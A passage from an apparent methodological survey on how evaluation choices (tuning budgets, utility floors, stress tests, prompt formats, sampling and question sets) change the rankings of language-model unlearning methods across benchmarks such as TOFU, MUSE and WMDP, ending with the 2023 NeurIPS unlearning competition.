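Cosma and Finke compared all six pairs of the four methods on four metrics and adjusted the p-values for the 24 tests. No pair differed significantly on M2, M4 or attack accuracy. Fine-tuning and SCRUB both had significantly higher retain accuracy than gradient ascent and NegGrad+, with an adjusted p-value of 0.046 for each of the four pairs.

An author could still have produced a ranking from the averages. These are the M2 scores.

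| Share of data to forget | Gradient ascent | NegGrad+ | Fine-tuning | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | -0.0008 | -0.0047 | -0.0011 | -0.0012 |
| 5% | -0.0010 | -0.0020 | -0.0013 | -0.0012 |
| 10% | -0.0017 | -0.0017 | -0.0021 | -0.0021 |

Gradient ascent is closest to zero in every row before rounding, so a paper could truthfully say that the method "ranks first at every forget-set size". The tests give no good reason to expect it to rank first again. On M4, all four methods score 0.506 when the forget set is 10% of the data.

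The M2 scores also depend on how Cosma and Finke define the typical match for retain-set records, and this definition can matter more than the choice of method. They use the median. Using the mean would raise NegGrad+'s score at 1% by 0.0023 and reverse the sign of 5 of the 12 scores in the table.

Cosma and Finke call the methods interchangeable on the representation measures, which is a stronger claim than their tests support. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that an experiment too small to detect a difference would also give a non-significant result.

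### When to report a tie

To show that two methods are equivalent, an evaluator has to decide how large a difference would matter. This margin should have a practical basis, such as a known level of noise, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the results. If the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, that is evidence that the methods are practically equivalent.

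*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI companions, uses three verdicts that would also suit unlearning evaluations. Two systems are "separable" if their difference is statistically significant and larger than the margin, "equivalent" if the 90% interval is entirely inside the margin, and "undetermined" otherwise.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how the software around a language model affects its safety scores. It set an equivalence margin of two percentage points because its authors thought no smaller difference could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. One set-up differed significantly from the baseline (adjusted p = 0.017) but was equivalent to it within that margin.

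Suppose two unlearning methods are as noisy as UNSIR, with ten trained models each, and the equivalence margin is two points. Each average has a standard error of 2.5, so if the results are independent, their difference has a standard error of 3.5. A five-point lead would have a 95% interval from about -2 to 12. The comparison is therefore "undetermined", and ranking one method above the other would claim too much. To show equivalence, the evaluator would need about 83 trained models per method to fit the 90% interval inside the margin, even if the two averages were identical. Starting both methods from the same trained models could reduce that number.

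When the evidence cannot separate methods, researchers should give them the same place in a ranking and say whether the methods are equivalent or their order is undetermined. Shared places can be awkward when the evidence cannot separate A from B, or B from C, but A clearly beats C. Giving each method a range of possible ranks avoids this problem. In *OpenUnlearning*, SimNPO narrowly leads RMU under the formula that includes privacy, but the lead rests on one published score for each method, so their order is undetermined and they should share first place.

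## Tuning budgets, utility floors and other limits

Running more seeds could settle whether SimNPO beats RMU, but only at the settings that Dorna and colleagues chose for each. Every evaluator decides how many settings to try per method, which score to use to pick the best one, how much utility a method may lose, when training stops, and how hard a tester may try to recover the forgotten knowledge. A comparison needs all of these choices, and changing any of them can help one method more than another.

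### How many settings each method gets

A larger tuning budget tends to raise a method's best score. If scores varied across settings like independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the best score and the mean would, on average, grow with the number of settings tried.

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

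These figures are only a guide, because researchers start from settings they expect to work rather than drawing them at random. They suggest that unequal budgets matter most when one method gets very few tries. Going from one setting to 12 gains 1.63 standard deviations, and going from 12 to 27 adds only 0.37. Much of this gain can be real, unlike the gain from a lucky seed, because a well-tuned method does work better, but the comparison becomes unfair when only some methods are tuned well.

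Dorna and colleagues say they allowed 27 trials per method for fairness, because tuning can greatly improve even simple baselines. The grids in their appendix contain 27 settings for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL. Based on the table above, the shortfall would disadvantage GradDiff by only about 0.13 standard deviations. Two of the paper's lead authors also helped design AltPO, which had the same budget as NPO.

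Giving methods equal tuning budgets does not guarantee that they are tuned equally well, because some have more settings to tune. GradDiff has two, so 20 trials cover five learning rates and four weights on the retain data. NPO has three, so 27 trials cover only three values of each. The grid's range also matters, because more trials within the grid cannot find a method's best values if they lie outside it. Wang and colleagues recommend a weight of 20 on NPO's retain term, while the grid in *OpenUnlearning* stops at 5. They tested different models, though, so 20 might not suit the model that Dorna and colleagues used.

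### The score that picks the settings

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility, excluding the privacy scores that need a retrained reference model. They defend tuning on the forget set. In ordinary machine learning, tuning on the test data inflates the score because the aim is to do well on new data. In TOFU and MUSE, the aim is to erase a known set of texts, so a developer may keep checking those texts until the model has forgotten them. The argument is weaker for WMDP, whose questions represent a much wider field of knowledge.

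Because this selection score rewards over-unlearning, a version of GradDiff that matched the retrained reference perfectly would not have been selected. Suppose a gentler GradDiff setting scored 0.40 for memorisation, 0.50 for privacy and 0.95 for utility. It would be discarded because its selection score would be 0.56, against 0.87 for the chosen version. But its final score, which includes privacy, would be 0.54, just above the 0.53 that put SimNPO first.

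Dorna and colleagues report that model selection can significantly affect rankings. They print two rankings with different winners, but both score the same tuned models, each with a different formula. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the final formula, not the selection rule. Measuring the selection rule's effect would require choosing again from all the trained versions using a different score.

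### Utility floors

A utility floor decided first place in the 2025 competition. A floor could also decide first place in *OpenUnlearning*, whose published ranking does not use one. This table applies three possible floors to the published utility scores and ranks the methods that meet each floor by memorisation and utility.

| Utility floor | Methods admitted | Winner | Winner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
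| 0.75 | 7 | GradDiff | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 5 | AltPO | 0.76 |
| 0.96 | 2 | NPO | 0.69 |

GradDiff misses the middle floor by 0.01. That floor would be easy to defend, because when Dorna and colleagues tested metrics, they themselves excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility. However, they applied that limit to TOFU's model utility alone, whereas the ranking's utility score also includes fluency. If the total also counts privacy, SimNPO wins at every floor, since it lost no utility.

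The timing of the floor matters as much as its level. If everyone had known in advance that the floor was 0.80, a slightly gentler GradDiff run might have met it and still won. An evaluator who adds the floor after seeing the scores can exclude a competing method that nobody had tuned to meet it.

Some comparisons have no utility floor. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, compare their method with ten rivals on TOFU by the plain average of utility and forgetting. When the task is to forget ten authors, five rivals have zero utility, yet their averages range from 0.40 to 0.47. All five still rank below every working method, so a floor would not have changed the winner. However, their scores are weak evidence of how they would do at gentler settings.

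### Model mixing

One way to avoid trading forgetting against utility is to make all methods equal on one of them and compare the other. Wang and colleagues proposed doing this by model mixing, which blends the weights of the unlearned model with those of the original. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the unlearned ones, the mixed model has the weights

(1 - α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the unlearned model). For each method, the evaluator finds the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a required share of the original's score on the retain set. The method with the lowest score on the forget set then wins. Wang and colleagues use extraction strength for both scores.

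Suppose the original model scores 0.80 on both the forget and retain sets. Method A lowers the forget score to 0.05 and the retain score to 0.40, while Method B lowers them to 0.30 and 0.70. Suppose also that scores change linearly with α.

If the evaluator requires 95% retention, both mixed models must score at least 0.76 on the retain set. Method A's retain score falls by 0.40 over the whole range, so it can go only a tenth of the way. Its forget score there is 0.80 - 0.1 × 0.75, or about 0.73. Method B, the milder method, loses only 0.10, so it can go four-tenths of the way and reach a better forget score of 0.80 - 0.4 × 0.50, or 0.60.

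| Required retention | A's α | A's forget score | B's α | B's forget score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.4 | 0.60 | B |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.30 | B |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | A |

The required retention is a utility floor, and lowering it far enough reverses the ranking. Wang and colleagues want it close to 100%.

They prefer mixing to tuning each method until retention is equal, because results change erratically with the settings and every new setting needs another run. Mixing changes the scores smoothly and needs no further training. In their plots, the scores mostly move in one direction as α rises, though not linearly.

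Their results on TOFU with a seven-billion-parameter Llama model include a few cases where methods had nearly equal retain scores. With 20 authors to forget, GradDiff, NPO and KL all kept a retain score of about 0.78, down from 0.83. (KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on retain data.) GradDiff's forget score was 0.10, KL's was 0.28 and NPO's was 0.37. With ten authors, the retain scores of NPO and GradDiff were again close, but NPO did better on forgetting, with a score of 0.11 against GradDiff's 0.34. Wang and colleagues conclude that well-tuned versions of gradient ascent can compete with newer methods, but whether GradDiff or NPO does better depends on the forget set.

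Other comparisons matched retain scores less closely. With 20 authors, gradient ascent ended with a retain score of 0.70 and RMU with 0.79, so gradient ascent could forget more by giving up more retain performance.

Dorna and colleagues object that this framework relies on extraction strength alone. Nobody has shown that this metric captures every aspect of unlearning, and it cannot penalise over-unlearning as a privacy score can. The framework also does not measure whether the model still writes fluently about the forget set. They add that it does not specify which metrics may guide tuning or whether the final ranking must use different ones. They concede that their own benchmark shares these weaknesses to a smaller degree.

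Most of these objections concern the metric, not the mixing. An evaluator could equalise TOFU's model utility instead, then compare privacy scores. Mixing is a more basic problem for deletion requests because it puts back part of the original model, which learned from the forget set. The ranking therefore describes blended models that a developer would not normally deploy, although Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing could also be useful in practice.

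### When training stops

The same experiments show how much the stopping point can matter. With ten authors to forget, KL narrowly led NPO after mixing, with a forget score of 0.095 against NPO's 0.110. When Wang and colleagues tuned KL's stopping point, its forget score fell to 0.023 and its retain score rose from 0.72 to 0.79. A researcher who tuned only KL could report a lead almost six times as large. Early stopping helped less clearly with two authors to forget, where KL kept more of its retain score but its forget score doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

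Training for a fixed number of epochs favours methods that happen to perform best at that point. A method that forgets quickly may have ruined the model by then, while a slow one may have barely started forgetting. Stopping when utility falls below a threshold, as MUSE did, gives slow methods more time.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead stop training once the score on the forget set reaches a preset threshold. In their main results, on questions about celebrities, every method has 0% accuracy on the forget set, so the methods are compared by what else each model lost. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on the retain set ranges from 58% for gradient ascent to 85% for SSIUU, the method they propose. This is the reverse of model mixing, which equalises retention and compares forgetting. Stopping at a threshold favours methods that do little other damage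 before reaching it, and does not reward a method that could forget more thoroughly.

### How four papers chose their settings

The four papers below illustrate different ways of choosing settings. They are examples and cannot show how common each practice is.

*OpenUnlearning* comes closest to an equal tuning budget. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, which proposes the methods BS-T and BS-S, uses less equal tuning grids on TOFU.

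| Method | Settings in the grid |
|---|---|
| GradDiff | 7 |
| NPO | 12 |
| WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent | 18 |
| SimNPO | 20 |
| RMU | 21 |
| BS-T and BS-S | 25 each |

BS-S has the highest total for all three models and all three forget-set sizes, by margins of 0.01 to 0.06. By the rough calculation above, trying 25 settings instead of 12 would raise the expected best score by about a third of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation across settings were 0.05, the gain would be 0.017, enough to explain the smallest leads over NPO but not the largest. The budget alone also does not easily explain a lead in all nine comparisons.

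That total is the paper's own aggregate. It uses the memorisation and utility scores from *OpenUnlearning* but leaves out privacy. Privacy can reasonably be left out of tuning when there is no retrained reference, but that reason does not apply to the final score here, because the paper has a retrained reference and reports its results. The retrained reference does outscore every method in all nine comparisons, so the total does not reward over-unlearning as obviously as the same formula did in *OpenUnlearning*.

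Both papers rank four of the same methods on the same one-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 authors to forget. These are their totals for memorisation and utility.

| Method | Dorna and colleagues | *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.47 |

GradDiff drops from first to third, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.17. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Dorna and colleagues searched over learning rates while the second paper used a single rate for every method on TOFU. It cannot explain all of it, because the retrained reference needs no unlearning settings, yet its memorisation score is 0.31 in one paper and 0.58 in the other.

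Other authors reuse settings or results from earlier papers. Yang and colleagues based the settings of the methods they tested on earlier studies. Zhang and colleagues reused published results for rival methods where they could, and ran their own method with the same base model and the same way of generating answers. Reusing earlier work saves computing time and protects authors from the suspicion that they ran rival methods badly. But it also carries over the earlier budgets and stopping rules, and settings that suited one model may not suit another.

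For some competing methods that change internal representations, Zhang and colleagues report the best checkpoint under a rule that limits utility loss. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* also selects among ten checkpoints on MUSE, one saved after each epoch. This selection is a form of tuning, so a full account of the tuning budget would include all ten checkpoints.

Zhang and colleagues fixed most of their method's settings, tuned one weight on validation data, and kept a term that protects utility, even though removing it raised their average on TOFU from 0.770 to 0.784 with 20 authors to forget. In a separate experiment, removing the term lowered accuracy on MMLU from 57.6% to 56.8%. The paper reports both versions, so readers can see this choice.

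### How hard a tester may try

An unlearned model can answer every forget-set question wrongly and still retain knowledge that further training would recover. Many evaluators therefore add a stress test, and must choose which kind to run and how intensive to make it.

Yang and colleagues ran three such tests after unlearning. In two, they trained the model further on a smaller or larger portion of the forgotten facts, then asked it about the others. In the third, they used general instructions unrelated to the forget set. SSIUU is GradDiff with an added penalty meant to keep knowledge from being hidden instead of erased. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy on forgotten facts, where lower is better.

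| Method | Small portion | Larger portion | Unrelated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| DPO, a preference method | 31.6% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| GradDiff | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| KLUE, another earlier method | 57.1% | 63.0% | 28.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |

The first two columns rank the methods similarly, with a tau of 0.81, but the second and third columns have a tau of only 0.05. RMU is last in one of these and second in the other, so an author could present it as fragile or robust by choosing the test. SSIUU comes first in all three columns, so its lead is more convincing than the ranking of the other methods. On a Qwen model, the tests in the last two columns agreed better, with a tau of 0.62.

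A stronger test is not always more informative. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some tests re-teach the model what they are supposed to detect. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, then trained a model that predates TOFU on some of them. Its accuracy on the other questions improved significantly. The model had no forgotten knowledge to recover, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. A similar improvement in an unlearned model therefore does not prove that unlearning failed.

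Prompts can also add information. In one earlier evaluation, testers used a computer-optimised prompt to raise a model's score on the WMDP biology questions. Feng and colleagues estimate that the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers it drew out amounted to about 1,430 bits, so it had room for the answers but may not have contained them. They also made a prompt with the help of a model that had already trained on the test questions, and it raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can therefore improve a score without undoing any unlearning, but this test doesn't show how much of the increase in the earlier evaluation came about this way.

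Re-teaching understates how well unlearning worked. A test can also overstate success if its format fails to elicit knowledge the model still has. Feng and colleagues found that the answer format could change how two unlearning methods compared. When the model had to choose a letter, both RMU and NPO made correct answers slightly harder to elicit than from the original model. When it had to write out the answer, RMU generally made correct answers harder to elicit, while NPO tended to make them easier to elicit.

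Further training also tended to recover unlearned material with fewer examples when the tester's data had the same format as the unlearning data. A fixed test can therefore be stricter for one method than for another, even if the tester spends the same effort on both.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may put into the model. Without such a limit, an author could test a new method less harshly than its rivals, or keep strengthening the test until only the new method withstood it. Feng and colleagues admit that their ways of measuring how much information a test adds are rough, and they tested only a few methods on academic benchmarks.

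For deletion benchmarks, an evaluator can also run the same test on the retrained reference and count only the extra improvement in the unlearned model, much as Dorna and colleagues did when they measured how metrics respond to relearning. This safeguard is harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, where there is usually no retrained reference, so readers depend more on the evaluator to say how much the test could have taught the model.

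## Prompt sets, answer formats and decoding

A model can also seem to regain forgotten knowledge without further training when the evaluator asks differently. Unlearning usually trains on a narrow range of texts or questions, so it can suppress an answer to some prompts but not others. It can also damage a skill that the test relies on, such as choosing a letter, so that the model fails questions even though it retains the answers. The evaluator chooses how to word the questions, how the model should answer and how many answers to collect. These choices often change the scores but less often change the ranking.

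### Shifted scores and reversed ranks

If method A leaks less than method B, new questions reverse their ranking only if they raise A's leakage more than B's by an amount larger than the original gap. Questions that add 15 points to every method's leakage make unlearning look worse but don't change the ranking.

In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods for making an eight-billion-parameter Llama model forget famous people. They asked the original model what it knew about each person, linked the facts into a network, and wrote questions that needed one, two or three links. For example, "Who wrote *The Shining*?" needs one link, and "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" needs two.

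The unlearned models answered 20.1% of one-link questions correctly on average, 27.0% of two-link questions and 33.9% of three-link questions. The original model's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 84.1% as links were added. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model answers one-link questions mostly in its middle layers, where unlearning does the most damage, while questions with more links also use earlier and later layers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* makes the related point that a model may still be able to infer an unlearned fact from other facts that imply it.

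All 12 methods leaked more on three-link questions than on direct ones, by 9.7 to 25.8 points, but only 4 of the 66 pairs of methods changed order (Kendall's tau = 0.88). In one of those pairs, NPO with retain training leaked 3.0 points less than gradient ascent on direct questions but slightly more on three-link questions, because its leakage rose by 15.6 points and gradient ascent's by 11.9. The method with the largest rise ranked last on both types of question.

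Replacing a name inside a two-link question with an alias raised average accuracy by another 2.4 points and changed no method's rank. Shah and colleagues' ranking of how well methods forget had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from RWKU, an earlier benchmark about famous people. Their results on harder questions are strong evidence that the older tests overstate forgetting, but only weak evidence that those tests rank the methods wrongly.

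### Wording

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) got very different results when they compared two methods, RMU and LLMU, on reworded questions. LLMU here combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retain data. They asked multiple-choice questions in the standard form, then tried rewordings, translations and worked examples from other subjects. The table shows accuracy on the standard questions and under whichever variation recovered the most. Lower accuracy means better forgetting.

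| Subject and model | LLMU, standard | RMU, standard | LLMU, most revealing | RMU, most revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General biology, Zephyr | 7.4% | 9.7% | 25.9% | 29.8% |
| General biology, Llama | 11.7% | 13.6% | 39.6% | 37.6% |
| WMDP biology, Zephyr | 18.5% | 14.6% | 25.4% | 29.3% |
| WMDP biology, Llama | 3.0% | 10.8% | 37.4% | 21.3% |
| WMDP computer security, Zephyr | 14.3% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 24.1% |
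| WMDP computer security, Llama | 1.0% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

The better method changes in five of the six rows. In two of those rows, the final gap is two points or less, but on WMDP biology with the Llama model, LLMU goes from nearly 8 points ahead to 16 points behind.

The standard columns are an unreliable starting point. Doshi and Stickland looked for settings and checkpoints that brought accuracy below 20% while keeping enough general ability, so the order below that line partly reflects where each search stopped. The right-hand columns take the highest score over many variations, so some of that score may be due to chance, as when reporting the best of several seeds.

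Many of the standard scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing because the models often gave no usable answer. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions each model answered. By that measure, RMU caused more forgetting than LLMU in all six rows, although LLMU had the lower standard score in four of them. Even with the same prompts, the ranking in those four rows therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts a non-answer as forgetting.

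Even the fixed text around a question can affect results. The unlearning method ECO trains a classifier to spot forget-set questions and scrambles the model's input when it finds one. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that the classifier in an early version relied on the header that the testing software adds to each WMDP question. The header names the topic, and the word "college" appeared only in the topics of retain questions. The classifier separated the two sets perfectly with the header, but without it, accuracy fell to 37%, which is below chance.

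### The order of the answer options

On WMDP, the unlearning score is often 100 minus the percentage of questions answered correctly. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, moved correct answers from position A to position D without changing the questions. GradDiff's score rose from 76.0 to 100, and gradient ascent's also reached 100.

Liao and colleagues explain that these models produced nearly the same gibberish for every question, with a strong bias towards option A. The figures fit a model that always picks A on a test where A is right 24% of the time, which gives an unlearning score of 76. When the correct answers in position A are moved to D, the model gets none right and scores 100. If every correct answer were in position A, it would score 0. An evaluator could therefore produce any score from 0 to 100 by choosing the order of the options.

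Liao and colleagues ran this check on three methods but did not report a ranking from it. The check would probably affect some methods more than others, because a model whose answers still depend on the content of the options has less position bias to exploit.

Asking each question with its options in every order controls for position bias, because a model that always picks A from four options then scores exactly 25%. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) did this for ten four-option questions, each in 24 orders, for a total of 240 versions. The original model answered 227 correctly (94.6%) and the unlearned model 114 (47.5%). Accuracy fell wherever the correct answer was placed, so position bias alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The unlearned model still scored well above chance, which suggests that some of the knowledge remained, although ten questions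 are too few for a precise estimate.

Accuracy averaged over all option orders can still hide unstable answers. In tests of ordinary models, *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also counts how often a model's choice changes when the options are rotated, and finds no consistent relationship between this rate and accuracy. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) applies a similar check to unlearned models, changing only the layout of a question, for example by using lowercase letters for the options.

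### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple choice also doesn't show what a model would write in answer to an open question. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods on WMDP with a Llama model, using both multiple-choice and free-text answers. They gave the free-text answers an entailment score, which is the share of responses that a separate language model judges to imply the correct answer. The original model scored 0.70.

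NPO and RMU were almost tied on multiple choice, with accuracies of 28% and 27%. In free text, RMU appeared to leak eight times as much as NPO, with entailment scores of 0.16 and 0.02, largely because NPO's output was broken. The NPO model repeated a meaningless string when asked about a risk in virus research. NPO had lowered the model's scores for all four answer letters together, while RMU had mainly changed their order. NPO also did much worse than RMU on utility tests that require written answers, such as following instructions and solving arithmetic problems.

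Fan and colleagues publish an overall ranking that averages each method's rank on four measures, forgetting and utility in each of the two formats. RMU has the best overall balance, although seven of the other 11 methods have lower entailment scores on the forget questions. Free text therefore helps RMU only if the evaluator uses it to measure utility as well as forgetting.

Scoring free text also requires choosing a judge, though the choice mattered little in this comparison. Fan and colleagues tried two entailment models of different sizes and a general-purpose language model. Most methods scored lower with the general-purpose model, but apart from ties, the 12 methods ranked in the same order under all three judges.

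The scoring criteria can matter more than the choice of judge model. Liao and colleagues replaced multiple choice with a judge that awards points for avoiding the topic, refusing clearly and offering a helpful alternative. They had trained their own method, TRU, on refusals with constructive alternatives. On WMDP biology, TRU scored 7.75 out of 10 for helpfulness, and none of the seven rival methods scored above 0.03. This shows that TRU produces the behaviour it was trained to produce, which a developer may well want. It is poor evidence that TRU removed more knowledge, since a model that had never learned the material would not necessarily refuse.

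Changing the format can also expose over-unlearning. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, gave an NPO model the WMDP biology questions with a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The model chose that option more than 90% of the time. With the usual four options, its accuracy was 26%, which looks like ideal forgetting.

### One answer or many

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word and so gives the same answer each time. Deployed systems often sample words according to their probabilities, so a user who asks again may get a different answer.

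If a single sampled answer reveals the forgotten fact with probability q, the chance that at least one of k answers reveals it is

1 - (1 - q)^k.

If q, the chance that a single sampled answer reveals the fact, is 1%, greedy decoding would probably never reveal it, but at least one of 128 samples would 72% of the time. The number of samples can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A always reveals 10% of the facts and none of the others, while method B has a 1% chance of revealing each fact per sample. B leaks less than A with one sample per question but more with eleven or more.

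Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed judging unlearning by the whole distribution of sampled answers, including its mean, its spread and bounds on leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this treats each answer separately, whereas an attacker can keep asking and needs only one success. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers, which they estimate from 200 samples per question.

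In the TOFU experiment, the model had to forget 20 authors, and its answers were scored by entailment. These results are for answers sampled from the model's full distribution, without restricting it to likelier words.

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.149 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
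| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.764 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Original model | 0.288 | 0.886 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues say that rankings mostly stay the same when the sampling settings change, and this table supports that. Only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap places, for a tau of 0.90. On the MUSE news articles, only one pair out of ten changes order, but it is the top two methods. BLUR-NPO leads by 0.12 to 0.15 with one sample, and RULE-NPO leads with two or more. The paper proposes RULE, so whether its own method ranks first on MUSE depends on the choice of k.

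Even the retrained reference reaches 0.622 with 128 samples, because a model with that many tries will often guess right. On MUSE, a reference model asked for the new number of Poland's bus route 666 to Hel gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. As with relearning tests, a rise in score is evidence of leftover knowledge only if it exceeds the reference's.

Ranking the methods by closeness to the reference, which suits a deletion request, gives a different order. RULE-GradDiff falls from first to last at both sample sizes. NPO is closest to the reference with one sample and LoUK with 128, and the tau between the one-sample and 128-sample rankings drops to 0.52. Sampling therefore preserves this order much less well than the order based on less leakage, which it preserves well.

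Measured leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches p. At a p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even when other settings encouraged variety. An author could therefore report 128 samples per question and still run a weak test. Greedy decoding also has a reasonable defence, as Liao and colleagues use it in their case studies to avoid rare outputs that reveal little about a model's usual behaviour.

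### Questions that mix forget and retain material

Most benchmarks use separate questions for the forget set and the retain set. Thaker and colleagues found this structure in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. This structure suits methods that only detect a forbidden topic, because each question clearly belongs to one set.

Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. The retrained reference model behaved as intended, inventing an answer about the forgotten author and answering correctly about the retained one. A model trained to prefer refusals tended to refuse both questions. ECO's scores on the retained author also fell sharply, though in one example it answered both questions correctly, even the one about the forgotten author. Gradient ascent scored lower than either method on separate retain questions, but pairing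 hardly affected its score. Such unequal effects can reverse a ranking of methods, although Thaker and colleagues do not rank them.

In an even simpler test, they took multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP unlearning data. The correct answer remained, and the original model generally did slightly better than before, but RMU's accuracy fell by 28%. A version of RMU with extra training for robustness did worse than random guessing in every category they report. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the method BLUR-NPO, has since built combined questions of this kind into a standard test.

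The choice of retain questions can change how methods rank even when the retain and forget questions don't overlap. Shah and colleagues tested retention on facts one link from the forgotten person and on common relations, such as who is married to whom, for less closely connected people. In-context unlearning, which puts the instruction to forget in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, retained 34.2% of the nearby facts, the lowest of the 12 methods, but 93.4% of the relations, the highest. Between the two tests, 22 of the 66 pairs of methods changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33. In this study, the choice of retain questions changed the ranking far more than the difficulty of the forget questions did.

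### Prompts as a sample

Any test set contains only some of the questions an evaluator could have asked, so a ranking of methods might change with a fresh set of the same kind. A bootstrap estimates how easily it would change. The evaluator draws questions at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, then scores every method on that sample and ranks them again. After thousands of draws, the evaluator can count how often each method keeps its place.

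Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, did this to his own results. He had ranked eight ordinary language models, not unlearning methods, by how consistently they extracted the structure of a written prompt over repeated attempts. The last-place model kept its rank in 99% of the draws, the seventh-place model in 86%, the middle four in only 27% to 48%, and the top two in 68% each.

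Readers could therefore identify the worst model from the table, but not the best. The leading model had usable results for only three prompts and the runner-up for 22, and their scores were close, at 0.96 and 0.94. Unlearning comparisons usually avoid uneven prompt counts by giving every method the same questions, but near-ties at the top are common there too.

For TOFU, an evaluator should resample authors rather than single questions, because a method that fails on one of the 20 questions about an author is more likely to fail on the others. If the per-question differences between two methods have a correlation of r among questions about the same author, the usual formula for clustered samples divides the number of questions by 1 + 19r to get the effective sample size. With r at 0.1, the 400 questions about 20 authors provide as much information as about 138 independent ones, and the 40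 questions about two authors as much as about 14.

Resampling can show only how much a ranking depends on which questions of a given kind were in the test. More multiple-choice questions would have made the near-tie between NPO and RMU more precise, but they would not have revealed that one of the two models could no longer write a sentence. An evaluator has to change the format and rank the methods again to find that out.

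## The NeurIPS unlearning competition: a ranking that mostly held

The best evidence that a ranking of unlearning methods can be stable comes from a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Afterwards, the organisers rescored the leading entries under several versions of their evaluation, and the order barely changed. They had wanted a common test because papers measured unlearning so inconsistently that nobody could compare their methods directly, as Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* explains.

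Entrants had to make a ResNet-18 image classifier, which predicted a person's age group from a photograph, forget certain people. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, and all the photographs of any one person went into the same set. A method had to finish in about 20% of the time retraining would take. 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions.

These are the top seven entries. After the step in the last column, each one repaired the model by training it further, mainly on the retain set.

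| Place | Entry | How it made the model forget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fanchuan | Pushed predictions on the forget set towards even guessing, then away from those on the retain set |
| 2 | Kookmin | Reset 30% of the convolutional weights, chosen by their gradients |
| 3 | Seif | Added random noise to the convolutional weights |
| 4 | Sebastian | Reset the smallest 99% of the weights |
| 5 | toshi_k and marvelworld | Mixed models from two different methods |
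| 6 | Amnesiacs | Reset the first and last layers |
| 7 | Sun | Reset the last layer and repeatedly added noise to random layers |

Entrants had little analytic flexibility. The organisers published the scoring formula in August 2023, before the competition opened, and ran all the code themselves on data the entrants never saw. They also kept the details of their attacks secret. Entrants could follow their scores on a public leaderboard, but the organisers based the final ranking on a new set of people to forget.

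### Unlearning as indistinguishability

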